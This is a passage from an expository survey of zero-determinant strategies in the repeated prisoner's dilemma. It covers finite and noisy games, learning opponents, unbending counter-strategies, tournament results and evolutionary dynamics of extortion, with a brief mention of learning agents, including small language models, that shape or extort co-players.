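Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund extended zero-determinant strategies to games of this kind, and Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, worked out how large δ has to be. Score-setting strategies exist if and only if δ is at least the larger of

(T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S).

With the usual payoffs these are ½ and ⅓, so δ must be at least ½, which means the game must last at least two rounds on average. Extortionate and generous strategies need δ to be strictly above the same threshold.

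The first fraction, ½, is also the lowest continuation probability δ at which the threat of permanent defection can deter a player from defecting. A player who exploits a cooperator once gains 2 extra points now but loses 2 points in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 when δ is ½, so the expected loss then equals the gain.

At δ = ½, X can hold Y's score at 2 by opening with a coin toss and then playing (1, 0, ½, 0). Two opponents provide a check:

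- If Y always defects, he expects 3 points in the opening round, the average of 5 and 1. X never cooperates again, so he gets 1 in each later round. The opening round and the later rounds each make up half of the expected play, which gives him 2.
- If Y always cooperates, X keeps cooperating once she has started, and she starts with probability ½ in each round. She defects in ½ of opening rounds, ¼ of second rounds and so on. Weighted by the chance that each round takes place, she defects in a third of the play, so Y gets 3 × ⅔ = 2.

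At this threshold X has no freedom in choosing the four probabilities, but she can still choose how to open. The same vector holds Y's score at 1 + 2p₀, so she can set it anywhere from 1 to 3 by changing only her probability of opening with cooperation. In longer games K also depends on the other probabilities, but holding Y at 1 still requires her to open with defection, and holding Y at 3 requires her to open with cooperation.

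*Equalizer zero-determinant strategy in discounted repeated Stackelberg asymmetric game* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2023) applies score-setting to security problems in which a defender commits to a strategy and an attacker responds. The time needed to compute the defender's best strategy can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, so the paper proposes a score-setting strategy as a substitute that needs less computation.

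### Extortion and generosity differ in the first move

An extortioner has to defect in the first round. If she cooperated against a player who always defects, her score would fall below P and his would rise above it, and nothing she did later could reverse this. That round affects the average when the game may end, although its effect would vanish in an endless game.

For χ = 3, δ must be at least 9/13, which means the game must last at least 3.25 rounds on average. At δ = 9/13, X opens with defection and then plays (1, 0, 7/9, 0). If her opponent always defects, she never cooperates, and both get 1. If he always cooperates, she defects in 4/11 of the expected rounds, so she gets 3.73 and he gets 1.91, as in the endless game.

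If X uses the same vector but cooperates in the first round, her strategy becomes generous, with χ = 3. Against a constant cooperator, both players score 3. A constant defector exploits her once, and then both defect until the game ends, so she scores 9/13 and he scores 29/13. She falls 30/13 short of the full-cooperation score, three times his shortfall of 10/13. A generous strategy must open with cooperation, because a single defection against a constant cooperator would put X's score above R and his below it.

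Short games also rule out low values of χ. Ichinose and Masuda derived the lowest feasible χ for each δ, which is the same for extortion and generosity. The last column of the table below shows how much Y can gain above P by always cooperating with an extortioner who uses that factor.

| δ | Average number of rounds | Lowest χ | Y's largest gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 6 | 0.50 |
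| 9/13 | 3.25 | 3 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.31 | 1.68 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.03 | 1.97 |

No strategy enforces the fair relation, χ = 1, if δ is below 1. Tit for tat still keeps the two players' totals within 5 points of each other, but in a short match the gap from one unanswered defection can be large relative to the score.

Ichinose and Masuda also prove that the only other memory-one strategies that force a linear relation in these games are those that cooperate with the same probability in every round, including the first. These strategies work for any δ, but under them X's score always falls when Y's rises. They are also the only ones Kangas found to still work when Y may quit.

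### Why an impatient opponent may refuse

If X designs her extortionate strategy for Y's discount factor δ, full cooperation remains his best reply, because his discounted score still rises with hers along the line she enforces. Full cooperation may stop being his best reply if he is less patient than her strategy assumes.

Suppose that X defects in the first round and then plays (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), the strategy for χ = 3 in the endless game. To gain anything, Y must first cooperate while X defects, scoring 0 instead of 1. If Y keeps cooperating, X starts to cooperate with probability 7/26 each round, so Y waits almost four rounds on average. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, constant cooperation gives Y a discounted average of 21δ/(26 − 15δ) per round. This exceeds the 1 from constant defection only if δ is above 13/18, or about 0.72.

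The larger the extortion factor X chooses, the more patient Y must be. When χ = 10 and X plays (32/41, 1/2, 7/41, 0), which again uses half the largest possible φ, the break-even value rises to about 0.89. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* therefore treats impatience as a further limit on the extortion factor.

Against the strategy for χ = 3, Y's best reply is constant defection when δ is below about 0.63, and constant cooperation only when δ is above about 0.89. At δ = 0.7 he does best to cooperate in the opening round and after mutual defection, and to defect otherwise. He cooperates to get X to cooperate, then exploits her as soon as she does. If X ignores Y's impatience, she may therefore face an opponent who neither always cooperates nor always defects.

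### How quickly averages approach the line

Even in an endless game, a player can only observe average scores over a finite number of rounds. In *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, Roemheld simulated the game of Chicken with R = 6, S = 2, T = 7 and P = 0. One strategy, (0.65, 0.55, 0.05, 0.25), should hold Y's score at 2.5. When Y chose moves by coin toss, Y averaged 2.43 in a single match of 7,000 rounds, and the mean over 10,000 matches was 2.50. An extortioner who demanded ten times Y's gain above 2 should score 3.61 against Y's 2.16. In a single match, the extortioner averaged 3.62 and Y averaged 2.18. Roemheld judged that averages usually came close enough to their targets within a few hundred rounds.

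The thesis also gives a general limit on the error, but it is much looser. For the extortioner against the coin-tosser, it limits the mean squared error after t rounds to at most about 1333/t, which still allows a typical error of more than 1 point after 1,000 rounds.

Most of the error in a single match is due to chance. In the score-setting match, Y's expected total can miss its target by at most 10 points, or 0.0014 a round, but his actual average missed by 0.07. X's random choices explain the difference, because they give Y's average a standard deviation of about 0.05 after 7,000 rounds.

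Luck affects Y's average score far more in shorter matches. If X plays (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in the usual prisoner's dilemma against a constant cooperator, the standard deviation of Y's average is about 0.34 after 100 rounds and 0.11 after 1,000. With the faster strategy (⅔, 0, ⅔, ⅓), these figures fall to 0.14 and 0.04. Ueda leaves open the general question of how to find the strategies that control the score most tightly.

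The cruder method that Boerlijst and colleagues described keeps a record, and it holds Y's total within 3 points of a target of 2 points a round in every match. A strategy that remembers only one round can control Y's expected score, but it can't control each match so closely.

### Misread moves

A player may misread the opponent's move or make a move they didn't intend. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) concentrates on misreading. In its model, each player sees a private signal of the opponent's move, good or bad, which is sometimes wrong. A player's payoff in a round depends on their own move and the signal, because a payoff that depended on the opponent's actual move would reveal it.

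Let η be the probability that X misreads Y's move. After both players cooperate, she cooperates with probability (1 − η)p₁ + ηp₂ instead of p₁, and her other three probabilities change in the same way. Y's own errors do not affect her control, because the linear relation she enforces between their scores holds however he arrives at his moves.

X can compensate for misreading Y's moves by reacting more sharply to them. If she misreads one move in ten, she can still hold Y's score at 2 by changing her cooperation probabilities from (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.925, 0.675, 0.2125, 0.0875). This works as long as the new probabilities all stay between 0 and 1.

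Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, studied games in which players can misread moves and the ending is uncertain. Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, then derived exact limits. The table applies their formulas to a game in which the moves actually played are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0 on average. The last two columns assume an endless game.

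| Chance of misreading | Lowest δ for score-setting | Scores X can set for Y | Lowest baseline for χ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 1.01 to 2.98 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 0.55 | 1.06 to 2.89 | 1.19 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 1.13 to 2.75 | 1.44 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.33 to 2.33 | Not feasible |

At 2/7, or about 29%, only one score remains, 5/3, and beyond that X can set none.

The baseline in the last column is the point where X's line crosses the diagonal. Strict extortion needs a baseline of P, which any misreading makes impossible. An extortioner facing a constant defector sometimes mistakes his defection for cooperation and cooperates in return, which raises his score above P and lowers hers below it. She could prevent this by never cooperating after she has defected, but then she could not reward real cooperation either. Exact generosity also fails, because X sometimes punishes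 a constant cooperator for a defection that never happened.

Hao and colleagues call the extortion that is still possible when players misread moves "weak" extortion. X still gains χ points for each point Y gains, but the baseline from which both scores are measured is higher than P, so she can score less than Y. For example, with χ = 3 and a 10% misreading rate, she can play (0.92, 0.47, 0.35, 0).

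| Y's strategy | s_X without errors | s_Y without errors | s_X with 10% misreading | s_Y with 10% misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3.57 | 2.15 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.27 |

When players make mistakes, a Y who always defects can leave X with a score below both his own and P, which could not happen under extortion without errors. Errors also slightly reduce what he gives up by refusing to cooperate, from 0.91 points a round to 0.88.

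Hao and colleagues stress that control is robust to noise, while Mamiya and colleagues, using similar mathematics, doubt that zero-determinant strategies could easily exist in the real world, where interactions are often noisy. The table supports Hao and colleagues when errors are rare and Mamiya and colleagues when they are common. Both groups also assume that X knows the error rate. If she misreads one move in ten and keeps playing (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), she no longer enforces any line.

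### Mistaken moves

If X plays the opposite of her intended move with probability e, her effective probability of cooperating always lies between e and 1 − e. This again rules out strict extortion, which requires her never to cooperate after mutual defection.

X can still set Y's score anywhere from 1 + 4e to 3 − 3e. At e = 0.1 the range is 1.4 to 2.7, which is narrower than with the same rate of misreading. If Y always defects, he averages at least 1.4, because he gains from the tenth of rounds in which X cooperates by accident, even if she always means to defect. If he always cooperates, he averages at most 2.7, because she defects by accident just as often.

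Errors do help extortioners in one case, when they meet each other. If the lines of two weak extortioners share a baseline of 1.44, their scores must lie where the lines cross, so each gets 1.44 instead of the 1 they would get without errors.

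## When a learning opponent gives in and when it does not

Against an extortioner, Y earns the most by always cooperating. Whether he ends up doing so depends on how he learns and whether he thinks X might lower her demand.

### The "evolutionary" player

Press and Dyson claim in their paper's title that some strategies dominate any "evolutionary" opponent. They mean a player who adjusts his strategy to raise his own score without considering X's score or strategy, however good he is at finding improvements. The alternative is a player with a theory of mind, who believes that X has a strategy of her own and could change it in response to what he does.

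In the Edge discussion of Press and Dyson's paper, Sigmund and Nowak objected to calling a learning opponent "evolutionary". They wrote that evolution needs a population and that these players "don't evolve but adapt". *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* also calls the word misleading, because in evolutionary game theory each player keeps a fixed strategy and improvement comes from selection. X would then be subject to selection too, and extortioners do much worse under selection than against a single learning opponent.

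The simplest "evolutionary" player climbs a gradient. He works out which small change to his four probabilities would raise his score fastest, makes it, and repeats. Suppose he starts from constant defection against an extortioner, X, with χ = 5. In the long run only mutual defection occurs, so at first only his probability of cooperating after mutual defection matters. If he cooperates once, he gets 0 points instead of 1. X may then cooperate for a while, and he gains 4 points in each round that she does. She cooperates for 3/7 of a round on average, which gives him 1.71 points, for a net gain of 0.71.

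Further cooperation also pays. The table shows the long-run scores if Y cooperates at random with a fixed probability.

| Y cooperates in | s_X | s_Y |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 1 | 1 |
| 25% of rounds | 1.86 | 1.17 |
| 50% of rounds | 2.64 | 1.33 |
| 75% of rounds | 3.34 | 1.47 |
| All rounds | 3.94 | 1.59 |

Y can adjust four probabilities, so he could take many other routes. Press and Dyson simulated some of them, with X holding χ at 5 and Y taking small steps in the direction that raised his score fastest. That direction depends on how easily Y can change each probability, so they tried ten sets of weights. All ten runs, and a much larger number of others, ended at about 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y, the highest scores on X's line. Press and Dyson did not prove that an uphill path to these scores always exists, but they thought it likely "at least for the conventional values" of the payoffs.

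### Whether every uphill path leads to cooperation

One such path is not enough for X, because Y might take another and stop where a large change would raise his score but no small one would. Chen and Zinger ruled this out for the infinitely repeated game when T + S lies between 2P and 2R. Under these conditions, Y ends up cooperating fully whichever path he takes, as long as his score keeps rising until it can rise no further. Their proof covers all zero-determinant strategies that make the two scores rise together, including the fair and generous ones.

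*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) extended the result to games in which later rounds count for less. It assumed the same limits on T + S and a discount factor high enough for zero-determinant strategies to exist. Against an extortioner, every path ends at a strategy that has Y cooperate in the first round, after mutual cooperation and after X has exploited him, so he never defects.

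The proof examines how small changes in each of Y's five probabilities affect his score. Raising any of the four that govern his replies never lowers it. Raising the fifth, his probability of cooperating in the first round, sometimes lowers it, because the effect depends on how he plays afterwards, but always raises it once the other four are high enough. The theorem assumes that X has designed her strategy for Y's discount factor. As the previous section showed, a less patient Y may do better by defecting.

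Outside these limits on T + S, Y can stop improving before it reaches its best score. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* reports simulations in which Y climbed the gradient against 100 zero-determinant strategies with χ from 1 to 20, starting from 100 random strategies against each. With R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 3, so that T + S is less than 2P, some runs against every one of the 100 strategies stopped at mutual defection, about 15% on average. With R = 2, S = −1, T = 7 and P = 0, so that T + S is more than 2R, 71 of the 100 strategies had an inferior stopping point, and about 8% of the runs against those 71 ended there. Most runs in both games still reached the best score.

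With the usual payoffs, X can rely on Y's score-raising steps to lead him to cooperate only if she uses a zero-determinant strategy. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* gives an example in which X instead uses the strategy (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), which is not zero-determinant. Y gets 2.57 against it by always cooperating and 1.06 by always defecting, yet about 61% of 100,000 runs ended with Y always defecting.

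The third and fourth probabilities explain the trap. If Y cooperates while X defects, she cooperates in the next round with probability 0.018, barely more than the 0.015 after mutual defection. So if he cooperates once, he loses about a point and gains almost nothing. If he kept cooperating, on average she would join him after 56 rounds and mutual cooperation would then last for 333. He never discovers this by changing his strategy in small steps. Making his search more random didn't reliably help either. In tests on 100 strategies with such traps, about half of the increases in randomness raised his average score, and about 16% lowered it.

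### Learners who judge a move by what it just earned

The gradient climber knows exactly how each small change would affect his long-run score. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* points out that a real player would have to know X's strategy or estimate it from many past rounds. Suppose Y always defects against an extortioner with χ = 5, then begins to cooperate after 1% of mutual defections. He gains an average of about 0.007 points a round, but with φ at half its maximum, he would need about 14,000 rounds for this gain to reach twice its standard error.

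Many learners do not estimate long-run scores. A reinforcement learner, for example, repeats moves that have scored well in the past. Suppose such a learner starts by choosing each move with a coin toss against an extortioner, X, with χ = 3. X cooperates in 7/24 of the rounds, so the learner averages 0.88 when it cooperates and 2.17 when it defects. It therefore defects more often, which eventually lowers its score to 1. If it had always cooperated, it would have averaged 1.91.

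Roemheld therefore expected such learners generally to miss full cooperation, because they overlook small advantages that each move brings in later rounds. The same coin-tosser would draw the same wrong conclusion against tit for tat, where he would average 1.5 when he cooperates and 3 when he defects, so the unfairness of X's terms is not the cause. A learner could avoid the mistake by comparing whole blocks of rounds, each played with a different strategy.

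Y's attempts to earn more lead to cooperation less often when X is learning too. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) paired two "selfish learners", each of whom tried small random changes of strategy and kept those that raised their own score. Cooperating cost a player 1 point and gave the other 2. Only about 6% of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. Against an extortioner, the changes that raise Y's score lead to cooperation because the extortioner's strategy stays fixed and rewards cooperation.

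McAvoy and colleagues then replaced one of the two selfish learners with one that had different aims. When the scores were far apart, this player mostly accepted changes that narrowed the gap, and when they were close, it mostly accepted changes that raised the total. Most pairs now reached mutual cooperation, even though the other player was still selfish. But a player with these aims does not fully cooperate with an extortioner, because doing so widens the gap.

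### The ultimatum-game reading

Press and Dyson argued that extortion becomes an ultimatum game if Y has a theory of mind. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but people often turn down offers they consider unfair. In their analogy, X's factor χ is her proposal, and Y can reject it by defecting.

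At χ = 3, Y loses 0.91 points a round by refusing, and X loses 2.73. If Y cares only about his own score, he has no reason to refuse unless refusing changes what X does later. If his refusal persuades her to play tit for tat and cooperate, his score rises from 1.91 under extortion to 3, a gain of 1.09 points a round. He would then make up the points lost in 100 rounds of refusal in about 83 rounds. At χ = 5, he would need only about 42, because he loses less by refusing and gains more from mutual cooperation.

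Unlike a player in the ordinary ultimatum game, Y can refuse in part. If he cooperates at random in half of the rounds against the extortioner with χ = 3, he lowers his own score by 0.39 points a round and X's by 1.16. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reported that people who faced an extortioner refused to cooperate fully.

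Press and Dyson advised X to leave her strategy in place and stop watching the game if Y has no theory of mind. If he has one, she should watch for signs of refusal and consider lowering χ, perhaps to 1. But if she has actually stopped watching, refusing only hurts him, and he might as well cooperate.

### Commitment, and an X who watches

A reader called Kindly raised an objection to this advice on the forum LessWrong, under a post by teageegeepea (2012), *"Extortionate" strategy beats tit-for-tat in iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If X plays one zero-determinant strategy but switches to another whenever she is doing badly after 100 moves, she is playing a strategy with a 100-move memory, not a zero-determinant strategy. Kindly concluded that the argument for extortion works only if X never changes her strategy, in which case "there is no place for bargaining".

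Suppose, for example, that X and Y play 1,000 rounds and X begins with χ = 3. She either keeps this strategy throughout or switches to tit for tat, opening with cooperation, if Y defects in all of the first 100 rounds. The table gives approximate totals for both plans, calculated from the long-run averages.

| X's plan | Y's reply | X's total | Y's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | Always cooperate | 3,727 | 1,909 |
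| Never revise | Defect for 100 rounds, then cooperate | 3,455 | 1,818 |
| Revise after 100 rounds of defection | Always cooperate | 3,727 | 1,909 |
| Revise after 100 rounds of defection | Defect for 100 rounds, then cooperate | 2,800 | 2,800 |

Y loses by refusing to give in if X never revises her strategy, but refusing earns him almost 900 points if she is ready to revise it. In that case full cooperation is no longer his best reply. Kindly's objection is therefore correct, because the result that Y does best by giving in does not apply when X watches and adjusts.

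The mathematics is still relevant to bargaining despite this objection. While X holds χ at one value, the scores from those rounds follow the line for that value, apart from a limited deviation, so she can enforce the current terms. But the mathematics does not determine which terms the players will settle on. That depends on what each believes about the other's willingness to hold out.

Y usually cannot tell whether X is still able to revise her strategy. In the example, if he refuses for 100 rounds, he loses about 91 points if she never revises it and gains about 891 if she does. If he cares only about his total, he should refuse when he thinks the chance that she will revise is above about 9%. X therefore wants him to believe that she cannot revise, which is harder for him to believe if he can see her watching the game.

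X can also benefit when Y can see her strategy. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* describes experiments with an unequal social dilemma in which some players chose a probability of cooperating. The paper compares this choice to an offer in the ultimatum game. Extortionate players who cooperated often enough got more cooperation when the other player could see this probability rather than only the resulting moves.

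Y can commit to a strategy just as X can. If he does so first and X has to adapt, she must decide whether to accept his terms.

### Unbending strategies

Y could commit in this way to one of Chen and Fu's unbending strategies. An extortioner playing against such a strategy scores less as she raises χ. Her score does not depend on φ, so she cannot make up the loss by changing how quickly she responds.

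With the usual payoffs, one group of unbending strategies consists of zero-determinant strategies whose lines cross the diagonal above (P, P). This group includes the generous strategies, which cut an extortioner's score as described earlier. In another group, Y always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never cooperates after exploiting X, and his other two probabilities of cooperating lie within certain limits. One example is the PSO Gambler, (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.1205), which earlier researchers found using particle swarm optimization, a search method. The table shows the scores when an extortioner plays against it.

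| χ | X's score | The PSO Gambler's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 2.61 | 2.46 |
| 1.5 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 1.86 | 1.17 |

The first small increase in χ above 1, the fair value, lowers X's score the most. At χ = 1, she never defects after mutual cooperation, and both players get 3. Above that, mutual cooperation lasts only until X defects, since the PSO Gambler never breaks it off, and a higher χ makes her defect sooner. After she defects, the Gambler cooperates only about half the time. When it doesn't cooperate, the two soon fall into mutual defection, which lasts about eight rounds on average because X never ends it.

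Pavlov also cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after exploiting X, but with the usual payoffs it is not unbending. It always defects after X exploits it, and Chen and Fu point out that Pavlov and an extortioner then never return to mutual cooperation. X therefore has no spells of mutual cooperation to prolong by demanding slightly less.

If X adjusts χ to raise her own score against an unbending Y, she keeps lowering it towards 1 and ends up playing like tit for tat. Chen and Fu also let her choose from a wider range of strategies that respond only to Y's last move, in a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 4. When Y used a zero-determinant strategy from the first group, X always ended up cooperating fully. Against some strategies, such as the PSO Gambler, she ended up either cooperating fully or always defecting, depending on where she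 started.

These results reverse the roles in Press and Dyson's test, where X held her strategy fixed and Y adapted. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes how an unbending opponent makes the extortioner choose between outscoring that opponent and earning more herself. At χ = 3, X still outscores the PSO Gambler by 0.6 points a round, but she earns 1.09 less than she would by being fair.

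An unbending Y also loses points. If X keeps χ at 3 whatever happens, the PSO Gambler gets 1.30 points a round, while a constant cooperator would get 1.91. Y gives up 0.61 points a round to lower X's score by 1.82. Like any other refusal, this benefits him only if she eventually responds. Chen and Fu acknowledge that Y may also find it hard to recognize extortion during a game, and that players who do recognize it may soon stop resisting because they score higher by giving in.

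Both players may also adapt at once. Chen and Fu varied how fast each player adapted, with Press and Dyson's fixed extortioner at one extreme and Chen and Fu's own fixed unbending player at the other. Between these extremes, the players' adjustments became a kind of arms race. Unbending players that adapted quickly could still bring about fairness and cooperation, provided they kept some of their unbending character. A player who always takes the immediate gain may lose that character and become easy to extort.

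### Learning algorithms that shape other learners

Computer scientists have built "opponent shaping" algorithms, which take account of how another learner will respond to them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recalls that an early version, LOLA, surprised its designers in 2018 by rediscovering tit for tat where ordinary learners had always defected. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested the approach with small language models. Two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and scored 1 each. The researchers then replaced one with a "shaper", which updated only after the other had updated five times and could therefore learn how its own play changed the other's. The shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and the learner 0.1. This is harsher than extortion in the strict sense, since the learner would have earned more by always defecting. The shaper is more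 like the X who exploits a reinforcement learner's habits than one who offers fixed terms.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that extortion between learners can turn into cooperation. They first trained an agent against random memory-one strategies until it could work out its opponent's strategy and adapt within a single match of 100 rounds. They then froze this agent's training and trained a second agent against it. The second learned to extort the first, drawing it into unfair cooperation and taking the larger share of the points. This is a looser standard of extortion than enforcing a fixed χ. When two such extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners could not do this, because their strategies are fixed. Agents trained only against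 another learner ended up defecting, as did agents told at the start whom they faced.

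## Extortioners in tournaments and evolving populations

In a tournament or an evolving population, an extortioner meets many kinds of player, including copies of herself, and her success depends on her total score over all these matches.

### Winning matches and scoring points

In 2012 Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament of 19 strategies for a commentary on Press and Dyson's paper. One entrant, EXTORT-2, was the extortioner with χ = 2 and cooperation probabilities (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0). Another, ZDGTFT-2, was a generous zero-determinant strategy with χ = 2, so its user falls twice as far short of R as its opponent does.

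Shulman reports that constant defection won the most matches but scored the fewest points. EXTORT-2 came second in matches won and second to last in points. ZDGTFT-2 scored the most points, about one percentage point ahead of generous tit for tat, which was about five ahead of ordinary tit for tat. Shulman doubted that so small a lead meant much. According to the Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments*, the commentary leaves the tournament's details unclear, and the library's authors had to guess how some of the entrants worked. But when Knight and colleagues reran the tournament, with matches of 2,000 rounds repeated 60 times each, EXTORT-2 again won many matches and ZDGTFT-2 again won few.

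Five strategies are enough to reproduce the pattern. The table gives each row strategy's long-run score against each column strategy, with ZDGTFT-2 played as (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4).

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | EXTORT-2 | ZDGTFT-2 | Average | Opponents outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 3 | 0.78 | 3 | 1.67 | 3 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.25 | 0 |
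| Tit for tat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.89 | 1.98 | 2 |
| EXTORT-2 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.77 | 2 |

ZDGTFT-2 finishes first without outscoring any opponent, and EXTORT-2 finishes last despite outscoring two. Each strategy's average includes a match against a copy of itself. Without those matches, constant defection would lead with 2.22, ahead of ZDGTFT-2 with 2.11, and EXTORT-2 would still be last.

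Freeman Dyson and Shulman drew opposite lessons from the 2012 results. In the Edge discussion with Press, Dyson called the reversal between the rankings by wins and by points dramatic. He thought evolution rewards wins and concluded that "cooperation loses and defection wins". Human cooperation, he thought, must have another source, such as competition between tribes, which would favor tribes whose members enjoy punishing cheaters. Shulman thought that points, rather than wins, matter in a population, as they did for tit for tat in Axelrod's tournaments. Many of the defector's wins also bring it few points. Against tit for tat, it gets 5 points in the first round, and then both players get 1 point per round for the rest of the match.

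Shulman is right about the usual models of evolution, in which players with higher average scores have more offspring or imitators, regardless of how many matches they win. Dyson's reading fits only very small populations, where a player can gain much by lowering a rival's score.

### What happens when extortioners become common

Suppose a few extortioners with χ = 3 enter a large population of unconditional cooperators, who earn 3 a round from one another. Players meet at random, and a strategy spreads if it earns more than average. At first an extortioner meets nearly all cooperators, so she earns 3.73 a round and her strategy spreads.

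As it spreads, extortioners meet one another more often, and each of those matches yields only 1. A cooperator gets 1.91 from an extortioner, so he now does better against extortioners than they do against themselves. If extortioners make up a fraction x of the population, the average scores are

extortioner: x + 3.73(1 − x)

cooperator: 1.91x + 3(1 − x).

The two groups' average payoffs are equal when the extortioners' share of the population, x, is 4/9. Extortioners do better below that share and cooperators do better above it, so the population settles there. Everyone then averages 2.52, which is less than the cooperators earned before the extortioners arrived.

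For other factors the share is (2χ − 2)/(2χ + 3).

| χ | Share of extortioners | Everyone's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 2.79 |
| 3 | 44% | 2.52 |
| 10 | 78% | 1.68 |
| 100 | 98% | 1.08 |

Greedier extortioners therefore become more numerous and score less. Constant defectors can also invade the mixture. If one enters when χ = 3, it scores 1 against each extortioner and 5 against each cooperator, for an average of 3.22.

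Extortioners cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players. In a long match against tit for tat, an extortioner ends up with 1 point a round, while the residents earn 3 from each other. Tit-for-tat players can, however, invade a population of extortioners. Against an extortioner, a tit-for-tat player earns 1 point a round, the same as another extortioner would, but tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other, so two of them are enough to give their strategy an advantage.

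A single cooperator can outscore the residents of a population of extortioners, because it gets 1.91 against them while they get 1 from each other. The incentive that makes an opponent give in to extortion therefore also lets cooperators back into the population. Shulman was mistaken in telling a reader that extortion would be "collectively stable" like constant defection, meaning that no single newcomer could outscore the residents.

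### Score-setters in evolving populations

Score-setting strategies fail in populations for a related reason. Adami and Hintze started from John Maynard Smith's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which requires that the strategy's users score higher against each other than a rare newcomer scores against them. If those scores are equal, the users must score higher against the newcomer than newcomers score against each other.

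A score-setter always ties on the first test because it gives the newcomer and its own copies the same score, K, so the second test decides the outcome. The table applies the second test to the strategy (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), for which K is 2.

| Rival | Score-setter against rival | Rival against itself | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.75 | 1 | Always defect |
| Pavlov | 2.45 | 3 | Pavlov |
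| "General cooperator" | 2.125 | 2.11 | Score-setter |
| Always cooperate | 3.67 | 3 | Score-setter |

Pavlov loses every match against the score-setter but still drives it to extinction from any starting mix of the two, because Pavlov players earn 3 points per round against each other.

These calculations assume endless matches and an infinite population, so Adami and Hintze also simulated a population of 1,024 agents. In every step, each agent played one move against eight others chosen at random, and then offspring of successful agents replaced 0.1% of the population. Each pair of agents played about 500 moves together on average. The simulations began with either 40% or 60% score-setters, and the remaining agents played Pavlov. The average of 40 runs followed the same course as the calculations.

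In a second set of simulations the strategies could mutate. The agents all began as score-setters, and mutations replaced individual probabilities with random numbers between 0 and 1. Over 50,000 steps the population evolved into something close to the general cooperator, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42), a forgiving strategy that had dominated the group's earlier simulations. This happened even though the score-setter beats the general cooperator when the two compete alone. The four probabilities of a score-setter must satisfy an exact relationship, so a random change to any of them almost always produces a strategy that no longer sets scores, and these mutants then compete with the original. Adami and Hintze call this mutational instability, and it would affect a score-setter even if it beat every rival strategy.

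### Players who recognize their own kind

Both kinds of strategy would do much better if players could avoid using them on each other. Adami and Hintze considered score-setters who carry a tag, cooperate with anyone who has the same tag, and set the score of everyone else. These players earn 3 from each other instead of 2. Against constant defectors, they win if they make up more than 20% of the population at the start.

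Extortioners would do even better if they could recognize each other and cooperate. With χ = 3, they would then earn more than unconditional cooperators whatever their share of the population, and would replace them completely instead of stopping at 4/9. Against tit for tat, they would win if they started with more than half of the population.

The advantage lasts only while other strategies can't recognize their opponents too. When Adami and Hintze gave defectors the same ability, the defectors cooperated among themselves and defected against the tagged score-setters, which then needed over 69% of the population to win. Rivals could also copy the tag. A player might instead recognize copies of itself by how they play, but that usually takes more than one round of memory, and rivals could evolve to mimic that behavior.

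Memory therefore matters in a population, even though it gives Y no advantage in a single match against a fixed memory-one strategy. Press and Dyson's averaging argument applies only to the scores against X, not to what a long-memory player earns against a copy of itself, and that score can decide which strategy spreads.

### Extortion as a step towards cooperation

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, found that extortioners can help cooperation evolve, although they do not last themselves. They used a donation game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 3. The payoffs are therefore T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Players occasionally compared their average score with a randomly chosen player's, and the higher that player's score, the more likely they were to copy the player's strategy. Now and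 then a player switched to a random strategy.

When constant defection and Pavlov were the only strategies available, the population spent most of its time defecting. The row player's scores in the table show why, and what changes when extortioners with χ = 2 join.

| | Against Pavlov | Against always defect | Against extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov | 2 | −0.5 | 0.42 |
| Always defect | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
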